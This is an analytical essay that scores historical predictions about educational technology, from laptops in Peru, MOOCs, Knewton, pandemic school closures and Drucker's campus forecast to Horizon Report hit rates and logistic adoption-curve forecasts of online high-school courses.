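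The gap in laptop access between the two groups of schools narrowed over time. The government began giving laptops to the comparison schools in 2011, and some of the original machines broke or disappeared. By 2019 the comparison schools had 0.4 laptops per pupil. But the results were the same for older pupils, who went through school when the gap was wider, so the narrowing probably does not explain why the researchers found no gain.

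A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools gives a better explanation. Teachers in the program were 35 percentage points more likely to have received training, but their digital skills were no better, and classroom use rose only a little. Use at home rose by 20 percentage points. The children became better at using this laptop, but hardly better at using ordinary computers or the internet.

Negroponte's project did not rely on teachers, because children were supposed to teach themselves. Ames found in her fieldwork that most children did not like the laptops and most of the others used them for music, videos and games. In Paraguay a charity provided more support than the project's founders had planned, improving schools' electricity and internet connections and paying for continuing help for teachers and children. Ames says the support made a difference but cost too much to keep up. Even so, most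 teachers gave up using the laptops in lessons, because pupils forgot to bring or charge them and a classroom might have only one socket.

These schools had more than one computer per pupil, which met Papert's condition, but they kept teaching in much the same way. Many were in remote places with limited electricity and no internet, so the trial is weaker evidence of what laptops with internet access could do.

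### Massive open online courses

A massive open online course, or MOOC, is open to anyone with an internet connection and usually consists of recorded lectures and computer-marked exercises. In late 2011 Stanford opened three such courses. Sebastian Thrun, who taught the one on artificial intelligence, then founded the online-course company Udacity.

In a spring 2012 Wired article quoted by Hack Education (2013), Thrun predicted that in ten years job applicants would boast of their Udacity degrees. He also predicted that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education, and that Udacity might be one of them. His apparent reasoning, according to Past Speaks' *Fifty years from now, there will be only ten institutions* (2012), was that nobody would pay for a local university of uncertain quality if the best universities put their courses online for free.

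The first forecast came due in 2022. By then Udacity was best known for short vocational courses it called "nanodegrees", and some applicants surely listed them. But a nanodegree is not a degree in the usual sense, so the forecast failed unless "degree" is read loosely.

The second prediction is not due until 2062, but no decline of the kind it requires has started. The world has roughly 20,000 universities and colleges. To reach ten in fifty years at a steady rate, the number would have to fall by about 14% a year, leaving only about 2,400 by now. The United States alone has more than that. The fall could still come late and suddenly, so this doesn't settle the question. Thrun himself seemed less sure by September 2016, when Kokalitcheva (2016) reported that he would send his son to a traditional university.

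The best record of how people used MOOCs comes from Harvard and MIT, which opened their data to researchers. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019), in *The MOOC Pivot*, examined 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people up to May 2018. About half of those who registered never opened the course. The table shows how many of the others passed.

| Share who completed the course | 2013–14 | 2014–15 | 2015–16 | 2016–17 | 2017–18 |
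|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened it | 5.0% | 5.9% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| Those who said they meant to finish | 11.5% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Those who paid for a certificate | 44.2% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 56.4% | 46.0% |

The first row makes MOOCs look worse than they were. Joining was free, and many people only wanted to look around. Daphne Koller, a co-founder of the MOOC company Coursera, and her colleagues had counted completion among those who meant to finish, and EDUCAUSE Review (2014) argued that researchers should do the same. On that measure the rate was several times higher, but about five in six still did not finish. Nearly half of those who paid did finish, probably because people who pay tend to be committed already. None of the three rates rose steadily, although the universities had several years to improve the courses.

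Students also became less likely to return. Of those who first joined in 2012–13, 38% registered for another Harvard or MIT course the next year, compared with about 10% of those who first joined in 2016–17. On this evidence, the companies did not get the growing group of lifelong students they had hoped for.

Thrun's forecast depended on MOOCs replacing universities, but many supporters cared more about reaching people who had no university to go to. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman had written that nothing had more potential to lift people out of poverty. *The MOOC Phenomenon* (Christensen, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2013) surveyed students in the University of Pennsylvania's 32 MOOCs and found that most were employed, well educated and in developed countries. They had joined mainly out of curiosity or to get ahead in their current jobs. *Who Takes MOOCs?*, the team's article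 in The New Republic, reports nearly 35,000 responses, but only from people who had completed at least one lecture. *Democratizing Education?* (Hansen and Reich, 2015) used registration records from 68 Harvard and MIT courses and found that the Americans who joined tended to live in richer and better-educated neighborhoods than the average American, and that the better-off among them were more likely to earn a certificate.

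Between 2012–13 and 2015–16, countries in the top group of the United Nations' Human Development Index supplied about 62% of the increase in MOOC enrollments, and the lowest group supplied under 2%. These figures come from Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, who nevertheless write that almost all the growth in participation came from the world's most affluent countries. MOOCs reached hundreds of thousands of people in middle-income countries, though very few in the poorest.

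By 2018 the main MOOC companies were charging for material that had been free. They were also helping universities sell online master's degrees to professionals, some for more than $20,000. These degrees were cheaper than most such degrees in America, but very different from free courses for people without access to a university. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente concluded that new technologies are "domesticated by existing cultures and systems", and predicted that MOOCs would neither transform higher education nor disappear.

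### Knewton's robot tutor

While MOOCs gave everyone the same lectures, the New York company Knewton promised to fit the material to each student. Its adaptive software, which publishers licensed for their digital textbooks, tracked students' answers to find where they were struggling and chose what they should see next. In October 2015 Knewton's founder, Jose Ferreira, called the software "a robot tutor in the sky that can semi-read your mind", in a public-radio story carried by WFDD.

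That claim is hard to test, but Ferreira had made more specific ones, which the blog Curmudgucation (2019) collected. He said the software would predict students' scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, so accurately that they would not need to take it. He also said it would tell students what to eat for breakfast to do well on a test that day. Students still take the SAT, and no school uses Knewton to advise them on breakfast.

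Ferreira had critics at the time. EdSurge's *What Knewton Does—and Doesn't—Know* (2015) set his claim beside a commentary by the consultant Michael Feldstein, who once called Knewton "snake oil". Pearson and other publishers began to pull back around 2017, according to *Wiley to Acquire Knewton's Assets* (Wan, 2019). Ferreira had already stepped down, and under a new chief executive the company began selling its own courses to colleges and students. The publisher Wiley bought Knewton in May 2019. In *Knewton Was Acquired For Less Than $17M*, Wan (2019) used Wiley's accounts to work out that the price was below $17 million. Investors had put in more than $180 million, so they got back less than a tenth of their money.

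Knewton's low sale price shows that it failed as a business, but not whether students learned from its software. The company said that more than 300 colleges were using its new courses when Wiley bought it. The courses cost $44 each and offered adaptive practice in subjects such as chemistry and statistics. This was useful to some students but fell far short of the predicted mind-reading.

### The school closures of 2020

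One well-known forecast expected half of American high-school courses to be online by 2019, but nearly all pupils were still learning in classrooms that year. Until 2020, promoters whose technology had failed could say that schools had never really tried it. That spring, governments closed schools and universities to well over a billion students because of Covid-19, and teachers who had never taught online had to start within days.

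Some people expected much of the change to last. In May 2020 New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, asked why the state still needed all its physical classrooms when it had so much technology. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University who had recently started an online-education company, predicted that technology companies would help the most famous universities expand enormously within ten years. He expected hundreds of universities ranked below the top fifty to close or shrink drastically in the same period.

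One lasting change was the spread of laptops and tablets, which American districts bought in large numbers, partly with federal relief money. Before the pandemic, about two-thirds of district leaders said they had a device for every middle- and high-school pupil. By March 2021 about 90% said so, according to the EdWeek Research Center, and the share reporting a device for every elementary pupil had doubled to 84%. Most schools kept the devices after they reopened.

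Online study in higher education also stayed above its pre-pandemic level. In autumn 2019, about 36% of American undergraduates took at least one course online, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. The share rose to about 75% in 2020 and was still above half two years later. Before the pandemic it had been growing by one or two percentage points a year, so that trend accounts for only a small part of the rise.

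By early 2022 nearly every American public school was again teaching in person full time, and full-time online schools enroll at most a few percent of pupils. New York City, the country's largest district, offered no general remote option when schools opened in September 2021. Galloway's deadline is 2030, but the wave of closures he described has not begun. MIT still admits only a little over a thousand first-year students a year.

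The closures were a poor test of how well online teaching can work. Teachers had no time to prepare, many children had no quiet room or reliable connection, and families were coping with illness and lost jobs. Average eighth-grade mathematics scores in the United States fell by eight points between 2019 and 2022, the largest drop the national assessment had recorded. Pupils' achievement generally fell more in districts that stayed remote for longer, which suggests that remote teaching was part of the cause.

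The school closures were a better test of whether schools return to their old form once they have equipment and experience. Parents wanted their children back in school for reasons that had little to do with software, including child care, meals and friends. A forecaster who thinks schools only deliver lessons will overlook these reasons.

The pandemic also came closest to meeting Papert's condition in a rich country. By 2021 almost every American pupil had a computer, usually with an internet connection. Five years later, schools still have age groups, a curriculum and exams. Papert gave no deadline, so five years may not be enough, but his defenders can no longer say that children lack computers.

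### Drucker's thirty years

In March 1997 the management writer Peter Drucker made a forecast for 2027. "Thirty years from now the big university campuses will be relics," he told Forbes, in an interview excerpted in *Drucker Says "Universities Won't Survive"*. He argued that the cost of higher education had risen as fast as the cost of health care, with no visible improvement in quality. Universities were starting to deliver lectures off campus by satellite and two-way video at a fraction of the cost. Duderstadt, a former president of the University of Michigan, which has one of those big campuses, wrote in *Transforming the University to Serve the Digital Age* that the interview had set off an amusing flurry of e-mail.

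Drucker's deadline is March 2027, three months away, and the forecast will fail. American colleges and universities enrolled about 14.5 million students in 1997 and enroll about 19 million now. Enrollment has fallen from its peak of about 21 million in 2010, but several public universities, including Ohio State and Texas A&M, still have more than 50,000 students at a single campus.

The number of degree-granting institutions fell from about 4,700 in 2012 to just under 4,000 a decade later, but that is about as many as there were in 1997, when Drucker made his prediction. Most of the colleges that closed were for-profit or small and private. If anything, students have moved toward the large campuses that he expected to disappear.

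Drucker was right that people would keep complaining about costs and that universities would teach far more courses at a distance. More than half of undergraduates now take at least one course online, but many of them live on or near the campus of the university that offers it. He assumed that a cheaper way to deliver lectures would replace the campus, but universities used it to add to what they already offered.

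### The later predictions scored

This table continues the earlier one.

| Prediction | Deadline | Access | Regular use | Replacement | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papert, 1984: the computer blows up the school | None; requires enough computers | Condition met in Peru's trial schools, and in most American schools by 2021 | — | Not so far | — |
| Drucker, 1997: big campuses become relics | 2027 | — | — | About to miss | — |
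| Papert, 1998: radical change in schools | 2008 | — | — | Missed | — |
| Negroponte, 2005: 100 to 150 million laptops | End of 2007, later 2008 | Missed; 370,500 by late 2008 and under 3 million in all | Small rise in class, larger at home in Peru | — | None found in Peru after ten years |
| Thrun, 2012: applicants boast of Udacity degrees | 2022 | — | Missed, unless nanodegrees count | — | — |
| Thrun, 2012: ten institutions left in the world | 2062 | — | — | Not due; no sign of it | — |
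| Ferreira, 2015: a robot tutor that half reads minds | None | — | — | — | Too vague to score |
| Galloway, 2020: hundreds of universities close or shrink | 2030 | — | — | Not due; no sign of it | — |

All three forecasts whose deadlines have passed failed, and Drucker's will soon fail too. Film, radio and television had mostly failed at the first level because few schools had the machines, so their promoters could argue that replacement had never been tested. American schools now have the machines, and they still have teachers and classrooms. A shortage of equipment therefore cannot explain why schools in 2026 look so much like the ones Papert expected to disappear, though it may explain why schools were still using books in 1923, despite Edison's forecast.

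## How far can the record of failed predictions be trusted?

Six of the predictions scored so far had deadlines that have already passed, and all six failed. But the sample is small, and it was not drawn at random. Even if 39% of such predictions came true, six chosen at random would all fail about one time in twenty.

### Why famous failures make a biased sample

People tend to remember a prediction when it was wrong and colourful. Suppose that 100 people make dated predictions and 40 turn out to be right. Later writers quote half of the 60 failures but only one in twenty of the 40 successes. Their list then contains 30 failures and 2 successes, a hit rate of about 6%, when the real rate was 40%. In general, if *h* is the real hit rate and writers keep a share *s* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures, their list will have a hit rate of

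*hs* / (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

The share of successes on the list equals the true share only if writers are equally likely to record successes and failures. Nobody knows how likely they are to record either one for predictions about schools, so there is no simple way to correct the list.

Some forecasts were about right, but they don't make good anecdotes. In 1966, the year Suppes promised an Aristotle for millions of children, David Sarnoff of the electronics company RCA said of its merger with the publisher Random House that RCA had the hardware and Random House the software. Fortune's *Technology Is Knocking at the Schoolhouse Door* (1966) replied that neither company yet had hardware or software for education, although electronics would improve teaching in time. An article in Phi Delta Kappan, an education magazine, looked ahead to 1970 and 1980 and expected change to be "evolutionary"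 and slower than many people supposed.

Promoters are also over-represented in the record. A teacher who expected next year's lessons to look like this year's had no reason to tell a newspaper. The famous failures are therefore weak evidence of how accurately informed people in general predicted the future of schools. They are better evidence of how reliable promoters' announcements are, so they can help a forecaster judge a new claim by a company founder.

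Missing dates distort the record in a less predictable direction. Darrow's prediction for "some day" could never be proved wrong. But a critic can also call an undated prediction a failure whenever it suits the argument, as someone could have done in 1976 with the tutor Suppes predicted. A fairer test would use forecasts that one organization published every year in the same form, so that whoever scores them can't select only those that make the best stories.

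### The Horizon Reports

The longest-running series of this kind about education began in 2004. Each year the New Media Consortium, an American association that technology companies had helped to found, asked a panel of experts to choose six technologies: two they expected to catch on within a year, two in two to three years, and two in four to five years. EDUCAUSE, an association for information technology in higher education, was the consortium's partner on the college edition. According to AACE's *Que sera, sera?*, the consortium added a school edition in 2009 and reorganised the reports in 2014, which tripled the number of topics by giving trends and challenges the same prominence as technologies.

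*The NMC Horizon Report* (2011), the consortium's third edition for schools, described six technologies as "likely to enter mainstream use" within one to five years. THE Journal's *6 Technologies That Will Change Education* (2011) told readers that the six "will have a profound impact on teaching and learning". The magazine turned the consortium's hedged claim about use into a stronger one, closer to a claim about results.

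Even the original wording is hard to score. *Technologies to Watch in Higher Education* (Carliner, 2011) collects the lists from the first eight college editions. The first list opened with learning objects (reusable pieces of digital lessons) and scalable vector graphics, an image format for web pages. That format is now standard across the web, but few teachers have heard of it, so a scorer could count it as a hit or as irrelevant. Ubiquitous wireless, on another early list, is an easy hit because colleges installed it almost everywhere.

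The 2011 college list was partly right and partly wrong, as usual. The panel chose mobile computing and e-books for the first year, augmented reality and game-based learning for the next two, and gesture-based computing and learning analytics (the use of data on students to adjust teaching) for the end of the period. In Hack Education's *What's on the Horizon for Ed Tech* (2011), Audrey Watters said the short-term choices felt right. They were right about phones and tablets, at least, but hardly anyone was teaching with gesture-based computing by 2016.

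Martin, Diaz and colleagues (2011), in *New technology trends in education*, were the first to test the series as a whole. They grouped the technologies from the 2004 to 2010 reports and checked whether academic papers about each one increased when the panel had said it would matter. They judged the predictions for seven of the 19 technologies (37%) to be accurate or only slightly late. The successes included social networking and mobile devices, and the overestimates included learning objects and augmented reality.

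Researchers later repeated the exercise on the school editions from 2011 to 2017, which contained 42 predictions. Many of these were about the same technologies, so the researchers judged 22 technologies in total. The predictions for nine of them (41%) were accurate or slightly late. The panels had overestimated another ten, including 3D printing, makerspaces (school workshops for building things) and digital badges. They had underestimated the other three, which were apps, game-based learning and online learning.

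The second group of researchers searched Google Scholar for papers with the technology's name and either "learning" or "education" in the title. To correct for the general growth of education research, they multiplied each year's count by the average yearly number of education papers and divided it by the number published that year. If papers on tablets doubled while education research as a whole doubled, the adjusted count would stay the same. The adjusted count still doesn't measure how many classrooms used the technology.

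Publications on a technology can increase long before schools use it, as happened with artificial intelligence. The school panels of 2016 and 2017 placed AI four to five years away. Adjusted publications on it rose by 841% between 2015 and 2018, so the prediction counted as accurate. But ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, and very few teachers or pupils were using anything like it in 2018. The prediction turned out fairly well, perhaps a year or two early, but no one could have known this from the number of publications at the time.

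Publication counts can also mislead because a forecast can prompt some of the papers that later appear to confirm it. Grussendorf (2018), in *A critical assessment of the NMC Horizon reports project*, sampled about forty articles from one leading journal that cited the reports. Most used the reports as neutral evidence that a technology was worth studying. One justified its work on gestures by noting that the 2011 report had named gesture-based computing.

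Martin and colleagues had good reasons for counting papers anyway. They first tried sales, but schools buy too small a share of most technologies to affect the market figures. For the college reports of 2010 to 2015, Martin, Lopez-Martin and colleagues also tried counting internet searches, but learned little once they narrowed the results to education (*Analysis of New Technology Trends in Education*, 2018).

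### What the forecasters found when they looked back

The New Media Consortium closed in December 2017, and EDUCAUSE bought the rights to its college Horizon Reports. The 2019 edition was the first to look back at earlier predictions, in a section called "Fail or Scale". In Young (2019), *New ‘Horizon Report’ Looks Back on What Past Predictions Got Wrong*, EDUCAUSE vice president Susan Grajek explained that academics had long complained of the reports' boosterism, and said that the value of such an exercise was not "to perfectly predict what's going to happen".

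Campus Technology's *3 Ed Tech Trends Stuck on the Horizon (and Why)* summarises the section's three essays. In one, Nicole Weber of the University of Wisconsin-Whitewater wrote about adaptive learning, which uses the kind of software Knewton sold. Since 2015 the panels had moved its expected arrival back and forth between one year and five years away. She concluded that it had not failed but had not scaled either, mainly because it took so much money, time and planning.

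Kevin Ashford-Rowe of the Queensland University of Technology covered augmented and virtual reality. The panel had put them two to three years away in 2016, and four to five years away in 2018. The headsets were uncomfortable, and lecturers needed a clearer idea of what students would gain from them. The third essay was by the futurist Bryan Alexander, who still thought games deserved a bigger role. The panels had repeatedly predicted that games would become important, then dropped them after 2015. He wrote that only a handful of classes used games by 2019, because budgets had fallen after the 2008 financial crisis and each lecturer had to find a game that suited a particular course.

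These verdicts conflict with the publication counts, which suggest that the prediction about virtual reality was accurate and that the panels underestimated games. Some of the difference may be real, since the counts were for schools and the essays were about colleges. But a researcher can write a paper about a headset that one class used for one afternoon, so the essays are probably closer to what most students experienced. The essays are also a selected sample, because EDUCAUSE chose three technologies whose adoption had stalled and none that had spread.

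Games appeared in six of the seven reports from 2004 to 2010 and in three of the seven school reports from 2011 to 2017, usually listed as two to three years away. Learning analytics never reached the one-year list in those school reports. The same delay in report after report suggests that the panels did not learn from it, though a delay in any single report could be bad luck.

On Hack Education in 2017, Watters complained that the panel had put digital badges four to five years away in 2015 and then never mentioned them again, without explaining whether they had succeeded or stalled. In 2016 the panel had predicted that online learning would be widely adopted within a year, though about 40% of American high schools offered no online classes. She was less interested in the errors than in what the predictions revealed about the forecasters' hopes.

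Grussendorf objects to who made the forecasts and why. Hardware makers, software developers and publishers set up the consortium in 1993 because they needed colleges to accept their products. Apple and Adobe, both founders, were still members decades later, and membership gave companies access to the expert panels. The consortium's staff told her that outside experts chose the topics after months of discussion. She accepts this, but thinks that a method designed to produce consensus will remove unusual views.

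She also suspects that the forecasts influenced the outcome. People downloaded the college reports at least three million times between 2014 and 2017. In her survey, 30 of 64 readers, mostly British, said the reports had influenced which technologies they chose to adopt. The readers chose to take part, so the share may not be typical. But if colleges bought technologies because a panel had predicted them, the panel's hit rate should have been higher than a detached observer's, and it was only around 40% on a lenient measure.

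The 2019 panel had one striking success. It predicted that chatbots acting as virtual assistants would reach mainstream adoption in four to five years, and students were using them in large numbers by 2023 or 2024. It predicted the same for blockchain, but most colleges made little use of it.

### Older expert panels

Experts were making forecasts with specific dates about education long before 2004. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts on behalf of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and 82 took part. About half were RAND staff or consultants. The experts answered four questionnaires, roughly two months apart, on one of six subjects. After each round, the researchers told them what the group had answered and asked those with unusual opinions for their reasons. This procedure, the Delphi method, lets experts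 consider each other's arguments without deferring to the most senior or persuasive person. The Horizon panels used a version of it.

For each event, the experts estimated the year by which it had a 50% chance of having happened. If they were well calibrated, about half the events should have happened by their median year. The table shows the events closest to education.

| Event | Median year | What happened |
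|---|---|---|
| Widespread use of simple teaching machines | 1974–79 | Missed; the machines had largely failed as a business |
| Widespread use of sophisticated teaching machines | 1974–79 | Missed; American schools had roughly one computer for every 125 pupils in 1983–84 |
| Automatic libraries that find and copy material | 1974–79 | About twenty years late |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–79 | About forty years late |
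| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | More than thirty years late |
| Education by recording information directly on the brain | 2600 | Not due |

All five events whose predicted dates have passed were late. If each had an even chance of being on time, all five would be late only about 3% of the time. The five aren't independent, though, because they all needed cheap, powerful computers, so one mistake about computers could have made all five forecasts too early. The researchers' summary of the world in 1984 described sophisticated teaching machines as "in general use". Quoting only that line would make the panel look foolish, but a critic in 1984 would have been wrong to conclude that the translator and the automatic library would never come.

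The experts' growing agreement did not mean their forecasts were more accurate. Across the repeated questions, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. After the researchers clarified the wording of the IQ question, its range narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000, which was a worse forecast, and the median moved from 1995 to 1990.

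Bell Canada, the telephone company, ran a Delphi study of educational technology in 1971. *How to Design, Structure and Perform a Delphi Study* (Doyle, 1974), by the study's co-author, reproduces two of its questions. One asked when, if ever, 20% of learning and study would take place at home using sophisticated technology, with separate answers for primary, secondary and higher education. This was a better question than most because it named a threshold and let people answer "never". Primary and secondary education had not reached the threshold by 1999, the end of the last dated period offered as an answer. They reached it everywhere for some months in 2020, when schools closed. Higher education has probably now reached it permanently.

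The other question described five stages in school design, from the traditional classroom, through shared open areas, to schools that held only occasional seminars, with most learning done elsewhere. Many North American districts built open-plan schools in the 1970s, and many later put the walls back. No school system had reached the last stage by 1999, and none has since. The panelists included librarians, researchers, administrators and teachers, so promoters are not the only people who have found such a future plausible enough to predict when it would arrive.

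These two studies are still known because someone wrote them up well. Linstone and Turoff (1975) estimated in *The Delphi Method* that there might already have been 1,000 or more Delphi studies on all subjects by 1974. Hardly anyone has gone back to check their forecasts against what happened.

### Technology forecasts in general

Schools might be unusually hard to predict, so forecasts about technology as a whole are a useful comparison. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate the forecasts on a five-point scale, and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "good" or better. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication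 and pervasive business use of computers, and the worst included human hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. That doesn't necessarily mean they expected that many to come true, and they denied that their book was an attempt to predict. Muehlhauser thinks they did expect it, because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 mean probabilities between 17% and 83%, so anything on the first list should have had a probability above 83%. If he is right, their forecasts came true about half as often as they expected.

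Kahn and Wiener's 45% is close to the 37% and 41% for the Horizon Reports, but this may be a coincidence. The judges of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts asked whether an innovation had appeared within 33 years, while those of the Horizon Reports asked whether researchers had written about it within about five. The differences between fields are more useful. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for computing and communications came true, against fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributed this to the long, steady improvement in the underlying technology. Such a trend should also make it easier to predict that schools will be able to afford a device, but not to predict what teachers will do with it.

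In 2013 Fye and colleagues compared a larger collection of technology forecasts from many sources. Short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones, and quantitative forecasts did better than those based on judgment. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen but worse at predicting when, which is consistent with the RAND panel's results. The predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

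Forecasts about education have erred mostly toward optimism. Every missed deadline in the earlier tables was too early, which could be because the tables selected famous failures. But selection can't explain the errors in the school Horizon Reports, which researchers scored in full. The panels overestimated ten technologies and underestimated three. The scores relied on publication counts, which are a poor measure but should, if anything, favor new technologies, so the optimism was probably real.

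### Predictions that came true

The clearest success is the internet in American schools. In his 1996 State of the Union address, President Bill Clinton set a goal of connecting every classroom and library in the country by 2000. The National Center for Education Statistics surveyed public schools almost every year, so the outcome is unusually easy to check.

| Autumn of | Schools with internet access | Classrooms and other teaching rooms with internet access |
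|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 35% | 3% |
| 1996 | 65% | 14% |
| 1998 | 89% | 51% |
| 2000 | 98% | 77% |
| 2003 | 100% | 93% |

Strictly, the classroom goal failed, since only 77% of classrooms were connected in 2000. But that share had been 3% six years earlier, and by 2003 nearly all classrooms were connected. No forecast about film or radio came nearly as close to being met. Schools exceeded another target, the Department of Education's mid-1990s recommendation of one modern computer for every five pupils. By 2003 they had one computer with internet access for every 4.4 pupils, and by 2005 one for every 3.8.

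Unlike the predictions in Edison's interviews, these goals had money behind them. Under a 1996 law, telephone companies paid into a fund that gave schools and libraries discounts worth up to $2.25 billion a year. Clinton therefore had more influence over the outcome than Edison, who could only offer to sell projectors. This makes the case weak evidence that outsiders can predict what schools will do, but good evidence that schools can acquire a technology within a decade when a government pays for much of it and the price is falling.

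Mobile devices were a more ordinary forecasting success. They accounted for nine of the 42 predictions in the school Horizon Reports, more than any other group, and became the most important classroom technology of the period. The panels had picked something families were already buying for themselves. Some older, more modest forecasts also came true. In 1913, for example, Edison's guests expected film to be a welcome addition to ordinary teaching.

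### How the hit rate depends on what counts as success

The same 22 technologies from the school Horizon Reports can produce very different hit rates. The third row of this table is a rough judgment about American schools. Mobile devices, apps, cloud software and online learning clearly pass, while game-based learning and free online content such as Khan Academy's videos are debatable.

| What counts as success | Technologies that pass | Hit rate |
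|---|---|---|
| Research grew at least as much as the panel implied | 12 | 55% |
| The panel was accurate or only slightly early | 9 | 41% |
| Ordinary classrooms used it regularly by about 2021 | 4 to 6 | 18% to 27% |
| It took over from teachers | 0 | 0% |

The panels never predicted replacement, so it would be unfair to hold the last row against them. But a reader of THE Journal who expected a "profound impact" might well have been thinking of something closer to that row.

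Ignoring the deadlines changes the assessment of the older predictions even more. Almost every American classroom can now show a film, receive a broadcast and run a program that sets and marks exercises. The promoters of film, radio, television and computers were all eventually right about access, although in some cases it came more than half a century late. They were all wrong about replacement, apart from a few years of television in Samoa.

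The effort to connect schools to the internet succeeded, but its results show the same range. By 2000, 98% of schools had access, but only 77% of teaching rooms did. Cuban had found that most teachers seldom used a computer in class and still gave the lessons themselves. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan studied the subsidies in California and found that the money had greatly increased the number of connected classrooms but had no measurable effect on pupils' test scores.

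## Why do adoption curves mislead forecasters?

The share of people who use a new technology often rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. Forecasters who draw the rest of the curve from a few years of data are often wrong, because early data show how fast use is growing but almost nothing about where it will level off.

The usual formula for an adoption curve is the logistic function:

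share(*t*) = *K* / (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t* is the year, *r* is the growth rate, and *K* is the *ceiling*, the share at which the curve levels off. While the share is far below the ceiling, it multiplies by about exp(*r*) each year, so an *r* of 0.44 means growth of about 55% a year. The midpoint, *t*₀, is the year the share reaches half its ceiling. The curve is steepest there, and growth slows afterwards because fewer potential users are left.

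### Half of all high-school courses by 2019

The forecast that half of American high-school courses would be online by 2019 came from a curve like this. Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, made it with Michael Horn and Curtis Johnson in their 2008 book *Disrupting Class*. *How Do We Transform Our Schools?*, an Education Next article based on the book, explains the method. The authors divided the share of courses that were online by the share that were not, and plotted the ratio on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line with slope *r*. They wrote that the slope is usually clear before the new technology reaches 2% or 3% of the total, and that a forecaster can then extend the line.

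Online enrollments grew from 45,000 in 2000 to about a million in 2007, when they made up about 1% of all courses. That implies a share of about 0.045% in 2000. A forecaster can work out the rest of the curve from these two shares, but only after choosing a ceiling.

Suppose first that the ceiling is 100%. The ratio of online courses to other courses grew 22.2-fold in seven years, from 0.00045 in 2000 to 1/99, or 0.0101, in 2007, so *r* = ln(22.2)/7 = 0.443. Twelve more years at that rate would multiply the ratio by about 203, to 2.05. The share in 2019 would be 2.05/3.05, or about 67%.

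If only 10% of courses will ever move online, the relevant ratio is the share that has moved divided by the share that still could. That ratio was 1/9 in 2007, and the same calculation gives *r* = 0.456 and a share of 9.6% in 2019.

| Year | Share online if the ceiling is 100% | Share online if the ceiling is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 2004 | 0.27% | 0.28% |
| 2007 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
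| 2010 | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 2014 | 18% | 7.3% |
| 2019 | 67% | 9.6% |

The two curves pass through the same points in 2000 and 2007, and in between they differ by only about 3%. Nobody was counting online enrollments that precisely, so the early data could not show whether online courses would take over high school or stay a small part of it.

Christensen and his co-authors had a reason to assume a high ceiling. In Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, a new product starts out worse than the old one but simpler and cheaper. It first sells to people who would otherwise have nothing, then improves until the old product's customers switch. Transistors went into hearing aids and pocket radios before they replaced vacuum tubes in large televisions. They wrote that if such a disruption is happening, the data will fall on a straight line. But while the share is still 1%, the data will also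 look very nearly straight if the ceiling is 10%, so the straight line was not evidence that a disruption was under way.

The book's forecast was lower than 67%. It predicted that online courses would reach 10% in about six years and about 50% by 2019, which implies an *r* of about 0.38. This lower forecast may come from fitting a line through all the years instead of only the first and last. *Online Education Cast as 'Disruptive Innovation'* (Trotter, 2008) quotes Christensen on the date: "Who knows if it is 2019, 2017, or 2020." Horn, in *10.5M PreK-12 students to take online courses by 2014, research firm predicts* (2009), recalled that the book had predicted 25% by 2014. That doesn't fit the method, because a straight line on a log-odds scale from 1% in 2007 to 50% in 2019 passes through about 13% in 2014.

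Even the growth rate was uncertain. Federal surveys counted 317,070 enrollments in distance courses in 2002–03 and 506,950 two years later, according to Education Next's *Six Insights from New NCES Data on K-12 Distance Education*. That is growth of about 26% a year, against 56% in the figures Christensen used. A curve that starts at 1% in 2007, keeps the 100% ceiling and uses the federal growth rate reaches only about 14% in 2019. Some of the difference could be because the federal surveys included distance courses that were not online. But a forecaster who had tried both sets of figures would have seen how much the forecast depended on them.

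### What happened to online courses

Online learning did grow. National estimates collected in *Is K-12 public education being disrupted?* (Reilly, 2017) put the share of pupils taking at least one online or partly online course at 1.5% in 2005–06, 2.1% in 2007–08, 3.0% in 2009–10 and about 5% in 2011–12. The first two figures come from surveys of school districts, and the last two are rougher. Most of these pupils took only one or two such courses, so the share of courses taken online was even lower.

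By 2014–15, about 2.7 million pupils were taking roughly 4.5 million online courses alongside their ordinary classes, according to an estimate by the Evergreen Education Group, a consultancy, that Education Week reported. Another 315,000 or so attended fully online schools the year before. If each of those 315,000 took six courses, pupils took about 6.4 million online courses in total. The forecast's figures for 2007 imply about 100 million courses of all kinds, so around 6% were online. This share is probably too high, because the count includes younger pupils and some courses that lasted only half a year. The forecast's straight line required about 13% by then, while the curve with a 10% ceiling gives about 7%. The data are too rough to establish that the ceiling was 10%, but they fit a low ceiling much better than a high one.

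In the target year, Digital Learning Collaborative's *Snapshot 2019* (2019) estimated that 310,000 pupils attended fully online schools that served whole states or regions, and that this number was growing about 6% a year. State virtual schools, which mostly provide single courses to pupils at ordinary schools, had just under a million course enrollments, more than half of them in Florida. Both sectors had largely stopped expanding into new states. Together they accounted for perhaps 3 million course enrollments.

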